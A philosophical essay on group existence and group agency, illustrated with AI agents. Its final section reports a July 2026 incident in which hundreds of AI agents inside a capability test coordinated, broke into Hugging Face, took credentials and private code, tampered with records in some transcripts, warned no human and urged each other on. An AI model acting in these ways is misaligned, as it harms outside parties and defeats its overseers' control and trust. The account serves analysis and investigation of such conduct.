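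Ross Cameron grants that tables and sums exist and asks what makes this true. On his view, the sum of the planner, the coder and the tester exists, but the three agents make this true. The sum is therefore not part of fundamental reality, and he says it does not "really" exist. Thomasson replies that such examples persuade us because a sentence about the agents trivially implies a sentence about their sum. She argues that if trivial inferences can take us from one sentence to another that seems to be about something different, we can't use them to arrive at a single true list of what is fundamental.

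A more practical complaint is that we learn little about what something is by proving that it exists. Flocke and Ritchie (2022), in *No "Easy" Answers to Ontological Category Questions*, point out that two philosophers can agree that there are numbers while one thinks they are fictional and the other thinks they are sets. Two developers could likewise agree that there is a team but disagree about whether it is identical to its three members. Rules about replacing members may settle that question, but they will not settle every question about what sort of thing a team is, such as whether it is a material object or something abstract.

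Flocke and Ritchie expect Thomasson to reply that such questions have no answers and that we should instead ask which concepts to use. They think this reply would concede that much of ontology is not easy. The concession may matter little to the developers, as long as the unanswered question makes no difference to anything they do.

### One meaning of "exists"

Hawley (2016), in *Comments on Ontology Made Easy by Amie Thomasson*, praises the book for not asking readers to accept relativism or several types of existence. Unlike Hirsch, Thomasson doesn't need "there is" to change meaning between communities. She needs only her rule, which is the same for every kind word. She can say that languages differ in which kind words they contain and in the conditions for applying them. A community without the word "team" can't mention teams as such, but it hasn't denied that there are any. A community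 that applies "team" only to living organisms means something else by "team", while "exists" can keep its meaning.

The collapse argument therefore doesn't threaten her view, because it requires two quantifiers. She can also take the nihilist to mean what he says and call him wrong. *Easy Ontology Made Easier* argues that this is more charitable than Hirsch's interpretation, because philosophers should know what they mean better than they know the answers to hard philosophical questions.

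Thomasson has the most trouble with sentences that don't name a kind of thing, such as "there are at least four things". Hirsch's communities disagree about these too, and she can't trace that disagreement to the conditions for applying "team". She has to say that such a sentence either gets its conditions from more specific words or has none, and that if it has none, neither community is right.

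## A parliament that decides: from a group existing to a group acting

An easy argument can show that the planner, the coder and the tester form a team without showing that the team wants or decides anything. Thomasson does not think the second claim follows trivially from the first. She mentions philosophers who have explained how a group could have intentions of its own, but she leaves the question open. Popescu tries to answer it with Thomasson's method, and she also distinguishes "there are groups" from "there are group agents".

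She starts from an ordinary remark about a parliament:

1. The Parliament takes decisions for us.
2. Taking a decision is an action.
3. Action implies agency, so whatever acts is an agent.
4. The Parliament is therefore an agent.
5. The Parliament is a group.
6. There is therefore a group agent.

Popescu presents this as three short arguments. One ends at line 4. Another adds line 5 and concludes that there is a property of group agency, since the Parliament has it. The last concludes that there are group agents. She treats line 1 as an undisputed fact and line 3 as a truth about meaning.

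She supports line 3 by distinguishing what someone does from what merely happens. If a branch falls on a car, nobody calls the branch the agent of the damage, and the owner can claim on her insurance. If the owner drives into a tree on purpose to fake an accident, she is the agent, and the insurer could sue her. Popescu thinks competent speakers make the same distinction for institutions. The Parliament adopts a law, but its dissolution by the President is something that happens to it. She concludes that the application conditions of "agency" hold for the Parliament as they do for the driver.

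### What "we built a house" requires

The argument assumes that "the Parliament" in line 1 refers to a single thing that made the decision. In *The Ontology of Collective Action*, Kirk Ludwig argues that the grammar of such sentences misleads us.

Take "We built a house". It may mean that each of us built her own house, which Ludwig calls the distributive reading, or that we built one house together, which he calls the collective reading. He explains the difference with a standard theory on which a verb of action tacitly says that there is an event of a certain type:

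- On the distributive reading, for each of us there is an event of building a house, and she alone is the agent of it.
- On the collective reading, there is an event of building a house, and each of us, and nobody else, is an agent of it.

The main difference is whether "each of us" or "there is an event" comes first. Either way, the agents are individual people. Ludwig denies that the group must be a builder, in addition to the people in it, for the sentence to be true, though he does not deny that there are groups.

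Groups with singular names look harder to treat in this way, because they outlive their members. In 1896 the United States Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation was constitutional, and in 1954 it reversed itself, although no justice took part in both rulings. Ludwig accounts for the reversal without supposing that something other than the justices changed its mind. He takes "the Supreme Court" to refer to everyone who ever serves on it, and the time of the action to determine which of them acted. The justices of 1954 together reversed a ruling that earlier members had made together. Line 1 of Popescu's argument can be read in the same way, to mean that the people who sit in the Parliament at the time take the decision together, with no further decision-maker required.

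Doing something together in Ludwig's sense is very easy. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Sara Chant, an alarm goes off if two switches are flipped at once. Two people each flip one, and neither knows about the alarm or the other person. They set off the alarm together, although they didn't intend to do anything together. Ludwig even holds that any agents who each do something also do something together, provided we count any combination of events as an event.

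### Popescu's reply

Popescu expects critics to call her premises controversial, since Ludwig denies that collective actions are actions in the primary sense. She replies that they assume a substantive view of existence, on which a thing must pass some test, such as causing something directly, before we admit that it exists. If there is no such test, she thinks, competent speakers can tell that the Parliament acts, just as they can tell that there is a parliament.

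This answers only part of Ludwig's position. He prefers to reserve "action" for what someone does directly, such as moving a finger, rather than by doing something else, and he says that groups as such do nothing directly. But he regards what to call an action as a matter of terminology. His analysis of "We built a house" is a claim about what the sentence means, not a test for existence, and Popescu's own argument depends on claims about meaning being right.

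The judgment of competent speakers doesn't settle the matter either. Ludwig agrees with them that the Parliament took a decision, but disagrees with Popescu about what this implies. Speakers distinguish the Parliament's decisions from its dissolution, but this doesn't show that the Parliament is an agent. We also distinguish building a house together from losing its roof in a storm, and nobody concludes that we are one agent. People seldom call a parliament "an agent". This is a philosopher's use of the word, and Popescu takes it to imply beliefs and aims. If "the Parliament takes decisions" is true whenever its members decide together, its truth doesn't show whether the Parliament also has beliefs and aims.

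Ludwig asks whether the truth of such sentences requires group agents, and sets aside whether some groups are in fact agents. He goes on to say that only individuals are agents, strictly speaking, but his analysis can't establish that by itself. It removes one reason for believing in group agents, and there may be others.

### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act

Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), look for those other reasons in how groups work. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that any agent must meet:

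- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

A group agent is a group that itself meets these conditions. Cooperation is not enough. List says that when workers strike or villagers work together to provide something for everyone, the individuals remain the agents, even if they share certain intentions.

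List thinks that firms and states are different, because economists and political scientists can't make sense of how they behave without ascribing goals and beliefs to them. He argues that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property, as we do with gravity. The reason is provisional because a better theory might not need the property. Some philosophers say that being an agent just is being something whose behaviour we can usefully interpret in this way. List takes successful interpretation only as evidence that the three conditions hold.

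List also suggests that we can think of a group agent as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. Our three agents blur that distinction, since they run on computers but divide their work as colleagues do. He notes that researchers on multi-agent AI systems have mostly studied how the agents interact, and have paid less attention to whether the whole system becomes an agent.

Ludwig accepts that this could happen if functionalism is true, the theory that mental states depend on the role they play and not on what they are made of. *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (2017) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the citizens of China together carry out the functions of one human mind and control a body that butters a slice of toast. If functionalism is true, Ludwig says, the whole system is an individual agent, and "it butters a slice of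 toast" is no more about the citizens than a sentence about Ludwig is about his molecules. Whether the planner, the coder and the tester make up an agent would then depend on how they are organised, and we could not find out by analysing the sentence "the team decided".

### Three agents vote on a release

List and Pettit think that some groups must hold views that differ from their members' views in order to be consistent. Suppose the payment page should go live only if its code is both correct and secure. The developer asks each agent whether the code is correct (P), whether it is secure (Q), and whether it is both (P and Q).

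| | P: correct | Q: secure | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coder | Yes | No | No |
| Tester | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority views are not, because most agents accept P, most accept Q and most reject "P and Q". List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

There are only four consistent ways to answer all three questions:

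- yes to everything;
- yes to P and no to the other two;
- yes to Q and no to the other two;
- no to everything.

Each of the first three departs from the majority on one question, and the last departs from it on two. A procedure that answers every question consistently must therefore overrule the majority on at least one. The agents could avoid this only by leaving a question open. If they leave "P and Q" open, for example, they accept P and accept Q without drawing the obvious conclusion.

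Suppose the developer installs a script that takes a majority vote on P and on Q and works out the answer to "P and Q" by logic. The script records "yes" three times and the page goes live, although two of the three agents think the code is not both correct and secure. Another script might take a vote on "P and Q" first, then on P and on Q, and reject any answer that contradicts the earlier ones. It would record "no", then "yes", and then "no" for Q against the majority, so the page would stay offline. The same opinions would produce opposite results because the developer ordered the questions differently.

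To work out the group's recorded answer to "P and Q", we need the members' answers to P and to Q as well as their votes on "P and Q". Suppose the coder had rejected P as well as Q. It would still reject "P and Q", so the vote on that question would still be one to two. But the majority would now reject P, so the first script would record "no" for "P and Q". List and Pettit hold that the difficulty affects any plausible method that settles each question solely by the votes on that question, whether by majority or otherwise.

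### The same result in every language

None of this depends on whether the three agents compose anything. A speaker of Nihilese can say that two agents accept P, two accept Q and two reject "P and Q", and that no consistent set of answers agrees with the majority every time. Speakers of Universalese and Restrictese can say the same if they count only the votes of single agents. (A universalist who also gave the planner + the coder a vote would get a different total.) In Carnap's terms, how the votes come out is an internal question with the same answer in each framework. All three communities also agree about what the script recorded and whether the page went live.

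The languages differ only if someone adds that the three agents make up a further thing, which accepts "P and Q". A speaker of Nihilese can say instead that the agents' answers, put through the script, yield "yes". Her sentence is true in the same circumstances as long as the group's view depends entirely on the members' contributions and the procedure. List and Pettit hold that it does, since a group agent's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions and so can't differ unless the contributions do. Hirsch's method of translation therefore works for group views of this sort, though it may fail for a group's pain that no member feels.

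The languages agree even in a more extreme case. Suppose there is a third requirement, that the page be accessible to blind users. The planner thinks the code meets every requirement except accessibility, the coder thinks it meets every requirement except security, and the tester thinks it meets every requirement except correctness. A majority of two to one judges that each requirement is met, so the first script releases the page, although every agent thinks it is unfit for release.

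Ludwig discusses a court with the same pattern of votes. A defendant is guilty only if there was a valid contract, he breached it, and the court followed due process. Each of three judges thinks a different condition isn't met, so a majority accepts each condition and the court's procedure requires a conviction. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the conviction can't be reduced to what the judges do individually, because none of them finds the defendant guilty. Ludwig replies that "finds guilty" has two senses. It can mean thinking the evidence proves guilt, which none of the judges does, or issuing an official verdict, which no judge can do alone. The judges issue the verdict together, and each intends that they convict if the votes come out this way.

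That last claim may not apply to our agents, since they may not know that there is a script. If they don't, then on Ludwig's account they would still release the page together, but unintentionally, like the two strangers who set off the alarm. To learn whether they released it intentionally, we would have to find out what each agent knew about the procedure.

### A group mind or a failed vote?

List and Pettit conclude from results of this kind that a rational group has to develop "a mind of its own". Irina Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, thinks they have assumed what they set out to prove. If a vote produces an inconsistent result, we could equally say that the members failed to form a group view or went along with whatever the rule produced. Researchers can also loosen the conditions on a voting rule until it gives results that most members accept.

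Spiegel's own account draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who traces human cooperation to people's ability to coordinate on a common goal, such as hunting an antelope. People who run to the same shelter in a storm do not share a goal in this sense, because each only wants to keep dry. Spiegel speaks of "synchronized individuals" where List and Pettit speak of group agents.

Her suggestion that the group has failed to form does not fit the scripted vote well, because the script gives a definite answer and the page goes live. But she is right that this takes no group mind, since a spreadsheet formula could do what the script does. The voting result shows that a group's official view can differ from the opinion of most or even all of its members. That concerns only the first of List's three conditions, the one about beliefs, and not what the group wants.

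We may also have to explain the group's decision by looking at its members. Suppose the coder thinks the code is correct but insecure, and wants to keep the page offline. Under the first script, the page would go live if the coder voted truthfully. If the coder also votes against P, the script records "no". Anyone who treated the group as a single agent would think it had changed its mind about correctness, when in fact one member had voted tactically.

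List and Pettit also argue that we can often describe and explain a collective more simply if we treat it as a single agent. Spiegel compares this with thermodynamics, whose laws are simpler than those of statistical mechanics but reduce to them. She concludes that a convenient way of describing people does not add anything to what exists. But physicists who accept the reduction do not deny that gases have temperatures. Her comparison counts against group agents that are independent of their members, which List and Pettit do not believe in. Her stronger point is that we could in principle explain what any group does by what individuals do, however complicated the explanation. List's argument requires that we can't do without group goals, and much of their disagreement is about whether being able to do without them in principle is enough to defeat it.

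Spiegel also rejects the argument that we need group agents to hold groups responsible, because any penalty ultimately falls on individuals, including employees who knew nothing. Her account of human groups may not cover groups of AI agents, because she thinks the members of a human group must share at least the intention to belong to it, and a developer can connect three programs that have no such intention.

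### "The swarm acted"

Suppose that faulty code reaches the payment page. The coder had shortened a test that ran too slowly, and the tester had skipped another to meet the planner's deadline. Either test would have caught the fault. Someone who has read Popescu might argue as follows:

1. The agents together let faulty code through.
2. If the agents in a swarm together do something, the swarm does it.
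3. So the swarm let faulty code through.
4. Whatever acts is an agent.
5. So the swarm is an agent.

We can confirm line 1 from the log, and line 2 is a reasonable rule for using the word "swarm". If line 3 means no more than line 1, even a nihilist can accept it as a plural description. But the two strangers who set off the alarm also did something together without forming a further agent, so line 4 is plausible only if "acts" means more than doing something together. The driver in Popescu's example is the agent of the damage because she hit the tree on purpose. To say that the swarm acted in that sense, we would need to know that it let the code through in pursuit of some goal, which does not follow from lines 1 and 2.

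Thomasson bans words that bring in unsupported predictions, which leads to the same conclusion. If a joint effect were enough to make the swarm an agent that aims to get code past the tests, we could predict that once the developer restores the two tests, the agents will find another way to get code past them. Nothing in the log supports that prediction.

People may overlook this gap with parliaments because they have so much other evidence about how parliaments behave. A parliament answers objections, signs agreements and may pass a new law when a court strikes down the old one. *How to tell if a group is an agent* sets a strict standard of evidence, under which only dealings like those we have with other people can in practice establish that a group is an agent. By that standard, the groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments, so a swarm that nobody can negotiate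 with would not qualify.

List's conditions allow other evidence. The developer could restore the two tests. If the faults then stop, the slow test and the deadline explain them well enough. If faulty code keeps getting through in new ways, even after she replaces the agents one at a time, and no single agent's instructions or aims explain it, she has a provisional reason to think that the swarm has a goal. Researchers have also begun to devise quantitative tests for goals that belong to a group as a whole.

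## Agents added one at a time: vague boundaries and counting

A developer has to decide which agents belong to a swarm before she can test whether the swarm has a goal. Contact between agents comes in degrees, so she may find no clear boundary.

Suppose the planner, the coder and the tester share one channel, and every message on it reaches all three. The channel carries no messages in case 0, one an hour in case 1, two an hour in case 2, and so on up to case 1,000, in which the agents are in constant contact and build the payment page together. Philosophers call this a sorites series, a run of cases in which neighbours hardly differ but the two ends differ greatly.

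A restrictivist who thinks that agents make up something when they work together will say that the three make up nothing in case 0 and something in case 1,000. David Lewis used series of this kind against restrictivism in 1986, and Sider later elaborated his argument. Korman (2010), in *The Argument from Vagueness*, sets it out in steps, which we can adapt to the agents:

1. If some groups of agents make up a further thing and others do not, there can be a series that runs from agents that definitely make up nothing to agents that definitely make up something, with only tiny differences between neighbouring cases.
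2. Such a series must contain either a sharp cut-off, with "no" in one case and "yes" in the next, or borderline cases, in which it is vague whether the agents make up anything.
3. There cannot be a sharp cut-off.
4. There cannot be borderline cases.
5. It is therefore false that some groups make up a further thing and others do not.

Lewis and Sider used the argument to support universalism. A nihilist can accept all five steps, so universalism follows only if some things make up something.

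### The case against a sharp cut-off

Suppose the agents make up something in case 500 but not in case 499. The cases differ by one message an hour, which hardly seems enough to explain why one of them contains an extra thing. Sider calls such a cut-off "metaphysically arbitrary". Korman contrasts this with a less troubling kind of arbitrariness, which lies in our words. The property of having 100,000 hairs or fewer is not odd. If "bald" stood for exactly that property, the only arbitrary thing would be that the word stood for it rather than for having 99,999 or fewer.

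Some philosophers accept a cut-off in composition. One could say that nothing explains why composition begins where it does, or that something we have overlooked explains it. Merricks's *Composition and Vagueness* (2005) defends a version of the second reply, on which composition begins where a new, non-redundant causal power appears. Korman also describes a view on which only conscious beings have parts, and consciousness has no borderline cases. On that view, the three agents would make up nothing until the case, if there is one, in which a conscious collective appeared. This removes the arbitrariness but implies that there are no tables.

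### The case against a vague boundary

Lewis and Sider rule out borderline cases by counting. Suppose that in case 500 it is vague whether the agents make up anything. To keep the numbers small, suppose too that no two of the agents make up anything by themselves, and that the world contains nothing except the three agents and whatever they all make up. If they make up something, there are four things, and otherwise there are three. It is then vague whether the following sentence is true:

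∃x ∃y ∃z ∃v (x ≠ y ∧ x ≠ z ∧ x ≠ v ∧ y ≠ z ∧ y ≠ v ∧ z ≠ v ∧ ∀w (w = x ∨ w = y ∨ w = z ∨ w = v))

In words, there are exactly four things. (If there are infinitely many numbers, this sentence is false in every case. Sider therefore counts only concrete objects, a category that leaves out numbers, sets and the like.)

"There are exactly four teams" is vague because "team" is a vague word, but the sentence above contains only "there is", "everything", the identity sign, "and", "or" and "not". The identity sign does not seem to be the source of the vagueness, since even in case 500 nothing is a borderline case of being the planner, which leaves "there is" and "everything".

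Lewis thought a word is vague when we have not decided between several precise meanings for it. For example, we have never settled exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Sider (2003), in *Against Vague Existence*, argues that this account does not work for "there is". Suppose the phrase had two precise meanings that gave different counts in case 500. The natural explanation would be that there is something made up of the three agents, which one meaning covers and the other leaves out. But anyone who offers this explanation has already asserted that there is such a thing, so it can't be vague whether there is.

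We can resist the counting argument without changing the meaning of "there is". Korman does this by rejecting the assumption that a vague sentence must contain a vague word. "Kripke is a kangaroo" is false (Saul Kripke was a philosopher), but no single word makes it false. Similarly, he thinks "there are exactly four things" can be vague even if none of its words is, because it is vague what exists.

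Vagueness about membership is less of a problem. Suppose the three agents work together all day and the developer adds a reviewer, which reads the channel once a month. It may be vague whether the reviewer is part of what the others make up. But if the others definitely make up one thing, with or without the reviewer, there are exactly five things, namely the four agents and the thing they make up. Korman makes this point with a cat that has one borderline part. So the developer can add agents to a large swarm one at a time, unsure at every step whether the new agent belongs, and still know how many swarms she has.

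### Hirsch's answer: several meanings of "there is"

Hirsch agrees with Lewis that vagueness comes from indecision about meaning. But if "there is" can mean different things in different languages, as modest variance implies, we may also be undecided about what we mean by it.

One community might say that agents make up something exactly when their channel carries more than 480 messages an hour, while another might require more than 520. At 500 messages an hour, "there are exactly four things" is true in the first community's language and false in the second's. English speakers hesitate over such cases, and nothing in the way they use "there is" favours either rule, so the sentence is vague in English, although it is precise in both imagined languages. *Quantifier variance* counts "there is" as a quantifier on each of these meanings because it keeps the same role in inference.

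Hirsch can avoid Sider's objection because he describes the two meanings by the circumstances in which whole sentences are true, rather than by which things the meanings cover. He can do that without mentioning anything that one of the meanings leaves out.

In *Against Vague and Unnatural Existence*, Sider (2009) makes a further complaint that also applies here. Someone who says "The channel carries more than 480 messages an hour" isn't claiming that there is one further thing, so the sentence doesn't look like a more precise version of "there is something that the agents make up". Sider admits that he may not be very confident in this intuition. He also grants that it has no force if quantifier variance is true, since the first community expresses the same proposition with a sentence that does begin with "there is".

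His case now rests only on the belief that one meaning of "there is" fits the world better than the others. If one does, "there is" would have that meaning rather than any other candidate, and it would not be vague. So Hirsch's answer to the counting argument is only as strong as his own case against a best meaning.

### Sud's question: is the vagueness in the world?

Sud argues in *Quantifier Variance, Vague Existence, and Metaphysical Vagueness* that Hirsch has not quite confined the vagueness to language, though he seems to have. Sud separates two claims that philosophers often conflate when they speak of vagueness in the world. The first is that for some states of affairs, it is indefinite whether they obtain. The second is that some vagueness does not come from our language or our limited knowledge. Sud thinks a quantifier variantist must accept the first claim but can reject the second.

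Ordinary vagueness does not require indefinite states of affairs. If it is vague whether Harry is bald, there are still many precise states of affairs, such as his having fewer than 20,000 hairs and his having fewer than 20,001. It is only indefinite which of these is Harry's being bald.

Sud thinks vague existence is different. To adapt his argument, imagine that the cases in our series are separate trios of agents, all running at the same time, and suppose it is definite that agents make up something exactly when they work together.

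1. At least one trio works together, though not definitely. Otherwise "working together" and "definitely working together" would apply to exactly the same trios, but we use the longer phrase more strictly.
2. This trio therefore makes up something, though not definitely.
3. That thing could not be made up of any other agents, so it does not definitely exist.
4. Everything has some property, and definitely, nothing has a property without existing.
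5. If the thing definitely had each of its properties, it would definitely exist. It therefore has some property that it does not definitely have, and its having that property is an indefinite state of affairs.

Lewis ridiculed the idea of a thing that only indefinitely exists by asking what it could be. Sud answers that we can't give an example, because we could correctly call something an example only if it were definitely one. But it doesn't follow that there are none. Similarly, if we line people up from shortest to tallest, there is definitely a last person who is not tall, but nobody is definitely that person.

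So the variantist is committed to indefinite states of affairs that seem to result from our indecision about words. One could take this as evidence that language does not explain vagueness, even in the case of baldness. A harsher critic could call this commitment absurd, because it comes close to making reality depend on how we talk. Sud suspects that variantists will reply that "state of affairs" varies in meaning along with "there is". Members of the community with the 480-message rule can truly say that there are no indefinite states of affairs of this kind, and a variantist regards their language as no worse than ours.

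This reply is plausible for the agents, whose messages are the same in every language. Sud does not claim that his argument is conclusive. A variantist could deny that states of affairs consist of particular things having particular properties, though Sud thinks the resulting logic would be awkward.

### Thomasson's answer: how many what?

Thomasson rejects the counting argument for a different reason. She holds that "thing" as ontologists use it has no application conditions, so "how many things are there?" has no answer until someone names a kind. Korman illustrates this sort of reply with the sentence "Jill is ready", which is neither true nor false until we know what she is supposed to be ready for. On this reply, "There are exactly four things" is likewise incomplete rather than vague.

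The answer to "How many agents are there?" is "three" in every case of the series. The answer to "How many teams are there?" is "none" in case 0 and "one" in case 1,000, but in case 500 there may be no definite answer, because "team" is vague. According to Thomasson's *Existence questions* (2008), children learn "dog" from clear examples. If people learn "team" the same way, it is not surprising that they have no rule for case 500.

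Korman suggests that to repair their argument, Lewis and Sider would need a precise kind word for which it can still be vague whether there is anything of that kind. Thomasson's rule for "exists" makes such a word hard to find. If "team" required more than 480 messages an hour, we could tell from the log whether there was a team. *But What Kind of Thing is a 'Fusion'?* also objects to counting without ordinary kind words. It argues that Sider's use of "concrete object" already presumes that any arrangement of matter forms something.

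The weak point of this answer is that we seem to understand "everything" without a word for a kind of thing in sentences such as "everything is identical to itself". Thomasson could reply that this sentence holds whatever kinds we consider, whereas a total depends on which kinds we include. In case 1,000, counting only agents gives three, while counting agents and teams gives four. Van Inwagen would not accept this, since he thinks the number of things is as determinate as the number of cats.

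### Counting the collectives in a log

Suppose a developer runs nine agents on three separate channels, with three agents on each. In the past hour, one channel carried 900 messages, another carried 500, and the third carried none. Her manager asks how many AI collectives there are.

| Rule for "AI collective" | Number | What would change the number if the rule stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Any two or more agents | 502 | Adding or removing agents |
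| Nothing counts, because agents never make up anything | 0 | Nothing |
| All the agents on a channel with more than 480 messages an hour | 2 | More or fewer messages |
| All the agents on a channel with more than 520 messages an hour | 1 | More or fewer messages |
| Agents that work together, in the everyday sense | 1, and a second borderline one | More or less cooperation |

(Nine agents allow 511 combinations, and nine of these contain only one agent, which leaves 502.)

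If Lewis and Sider are right, and "AI collective" means anything made up of several agents, there are either 502 AI collectives or none. Neither number depends on whether the agents have ever exchanged a message, so neither would help the manager learn which agents are working together. The developer would have to answer that question in the plural, by listing the agents on each busy channel.

Hirsch would let her say in ordinary English that there is definitely one collective and that it is vague whether there is a second. She could also speak more precisely by setting a threshold of 480 or 520, and neither choice would be a mistake about the world. Thomasson would tell her to choose the conditions for "AI collective" and then check the log for the answer. Both would regard the threshold as a convention, and the counts of 900, 500 and 0 messages as facts that no convention can change.

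Any exact threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but this is harmless, as it is with "bald", because the threshold only marks where a word applies. Some thresholds are still more useful than others. For instance, the developer might find that when a channel carries fewer than 300 messages an hour, the tester's reports reach the coder too late and faulty code goes live. That change comes from how the agents interact, and it would be a good reason to draw the line at 300.

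Next month the manager may read that the number of collectives has risen from one to two. The agents on another channel may have started to exchange more messages, or the developer may only have lowered the threshold from 520 to 480. To find out, he can ask her to apply the same rule to both months' logs.

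## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: what fixing the wording leaves open

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. News reports soon spoke of a "swarm", so we can use the event to see how much depends on that word. The outside researchers who investigated had far more text than they could read and no access to the main model involved, whereas a developer with nine agents can read her whole log and run the agents again with one missing.

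OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models find and exploit security flaws. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did instead. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

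Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help where other agents could see it, and others soon began posting there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

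In its technical report, OpenAI writes that agents ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. They estimate that these cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading and made mistakes, some of which the researchers noticed only late. The researchers also could not rule out that these agents had misled them, since the same model had taken part in the attack.

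### The event told twice

With "the swarm" as its subject, the story goes like this:

> In July 2026 a swarm formed at OpenAI. It divided up its work, broke into Hugging Face and took private code and data. It wanted to find out how its tests were marked.

In plural description, it goes like this:

In July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI began exchanging messages. They divided up their work, and about 700 of them together broke into Hugging Face and took private code and data. Most of the 700 seem to have been trying to find out how their tests were marked.

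If we apply Chalmers's test and stop using the words "swarm" and "collective", the claims about the event fall into three lists.

Some claims differ only in their wording:

- A swarm formed, or many agents began to work together.
- The swarm broke into Hugging Face, or about 700 agents did so together.
- The agents made up one further thing, or there were only the agents.

Other claims are the same in both versions:

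- how many agents used the board, and how many messages they sent
- which agents handed out work, and which agents took it on
- what the attackers took from Hugging Face
- that some agents refused to take part

And some claims remain in dispute whichever version we use:

- The group had an aim that its members lacked.
- It would have gone on without particular agents.
- It had a leader.
- Someone in particular must answer for the attack.

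Sider would object that whether the agents together formed one further thing is a question of fact. But he could not point to any message or stolen file that would have been different if the answer were.

Someone who says "the swarm tampered with its records" seems to be describing the whole group, while someone who speaks of "agents" in the plural has to say how many did it. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and all the cases they found were small tests. "The swarm warned nobody" is more accurate, because no agent in the transcripts alerted a human, and only three to six considered it.

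"The swarm knew that the attack was wrong" is true of many agents but not obviously of all. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and most of these carried on. OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), quotes some that refused, including one that wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical. We won't."

The singular can also mislead people about how many agents were involved. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that "the agent" had not been trying to break things. A reader who took this to mean there was only one attacker would be wrong about the facts.

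### Did the group have an aim that its members lacked?

Fortune also reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that marks the tasks. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had found each answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

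Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. Each attacker could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
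| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The AI agents labelled the scorer as the main reason for about 60 attackers and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30, so the July account was partly right. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour.

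If the labels are roughly right, nearly every member had the aim that people ascribe to the swarm. This is unsurprising, since most of the agents were copies of one model and many were stuck in the same way. The plural description is then enough, because the agents wanted the same thing and worked on it together. List's conditions for group agency also require the group itself to have goals and act on them.

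Stronger evidence for a group aim is that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results could help others. One agent had promised to run such an experiment and wrote, "We should obey collective." It then tried to put the experiment off, but apparently decided to go ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access and tools that the others might use.

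No agent was instructed to do any of this, but the agents had adopted the aim themselves. We would have evidence of an aim that the members lacked if their joint work had kept moving towards a result that none of them was pursuing. Wijk and colleagues describe no such case.

Someone who believes in a group aim might reply that many attackers had no clear idea how the attack would help them and went on because the others did. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorised, then carried on after a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. So the agents together may have done things that many of them would not have done alone, and a developer who tested them one at a time could have missed the danger. However, this shows only that the agents influenced one another, which both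 versions of the story can include.

The difference between an aim and an outcome also explains an apparent contradiction. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". Wijk and colleagues write that by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to get past the scorer. The two statements are compatible once the word "collective" is removed, because the agents broke into Hugging Face but did not fool the scorer. This leaves open which of the two they were trying to do. If they were trying to fool the scorer, as Wijk and colleagues think, they failed.

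To test for a group goal, an experimenter would have to block one route and replace some members, as the developer could with her three agents. Something a little like this happened by accident. By 13 July, Hugging Face was no longer the agents' main target, and many of those still running had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own systems. But each had its own reasons to do so, which explain the change of target as well as a group goal would. Formal tests need repeated trials, and OpenAI has withdrawn the research model from use, even by its own researchers.

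### Would it have gone on without particular agents?

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. The eleven agents that AI analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

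The attack may therefore have depended on its coordinators. But many other agents stopped when the coordinators did, and the attackers had learned little about the scorer, so the rest had less reason to continue. We can't separate these causes from a single case.

A few agents clearly mattered a great deal. One agent found working credentials on 10 July and a first way into Hugging Face's systems the next morning. Another agent confirmed the discovery, and within hours the share of long-standing board users taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. We don't know whether another agent would soon have found the same things.

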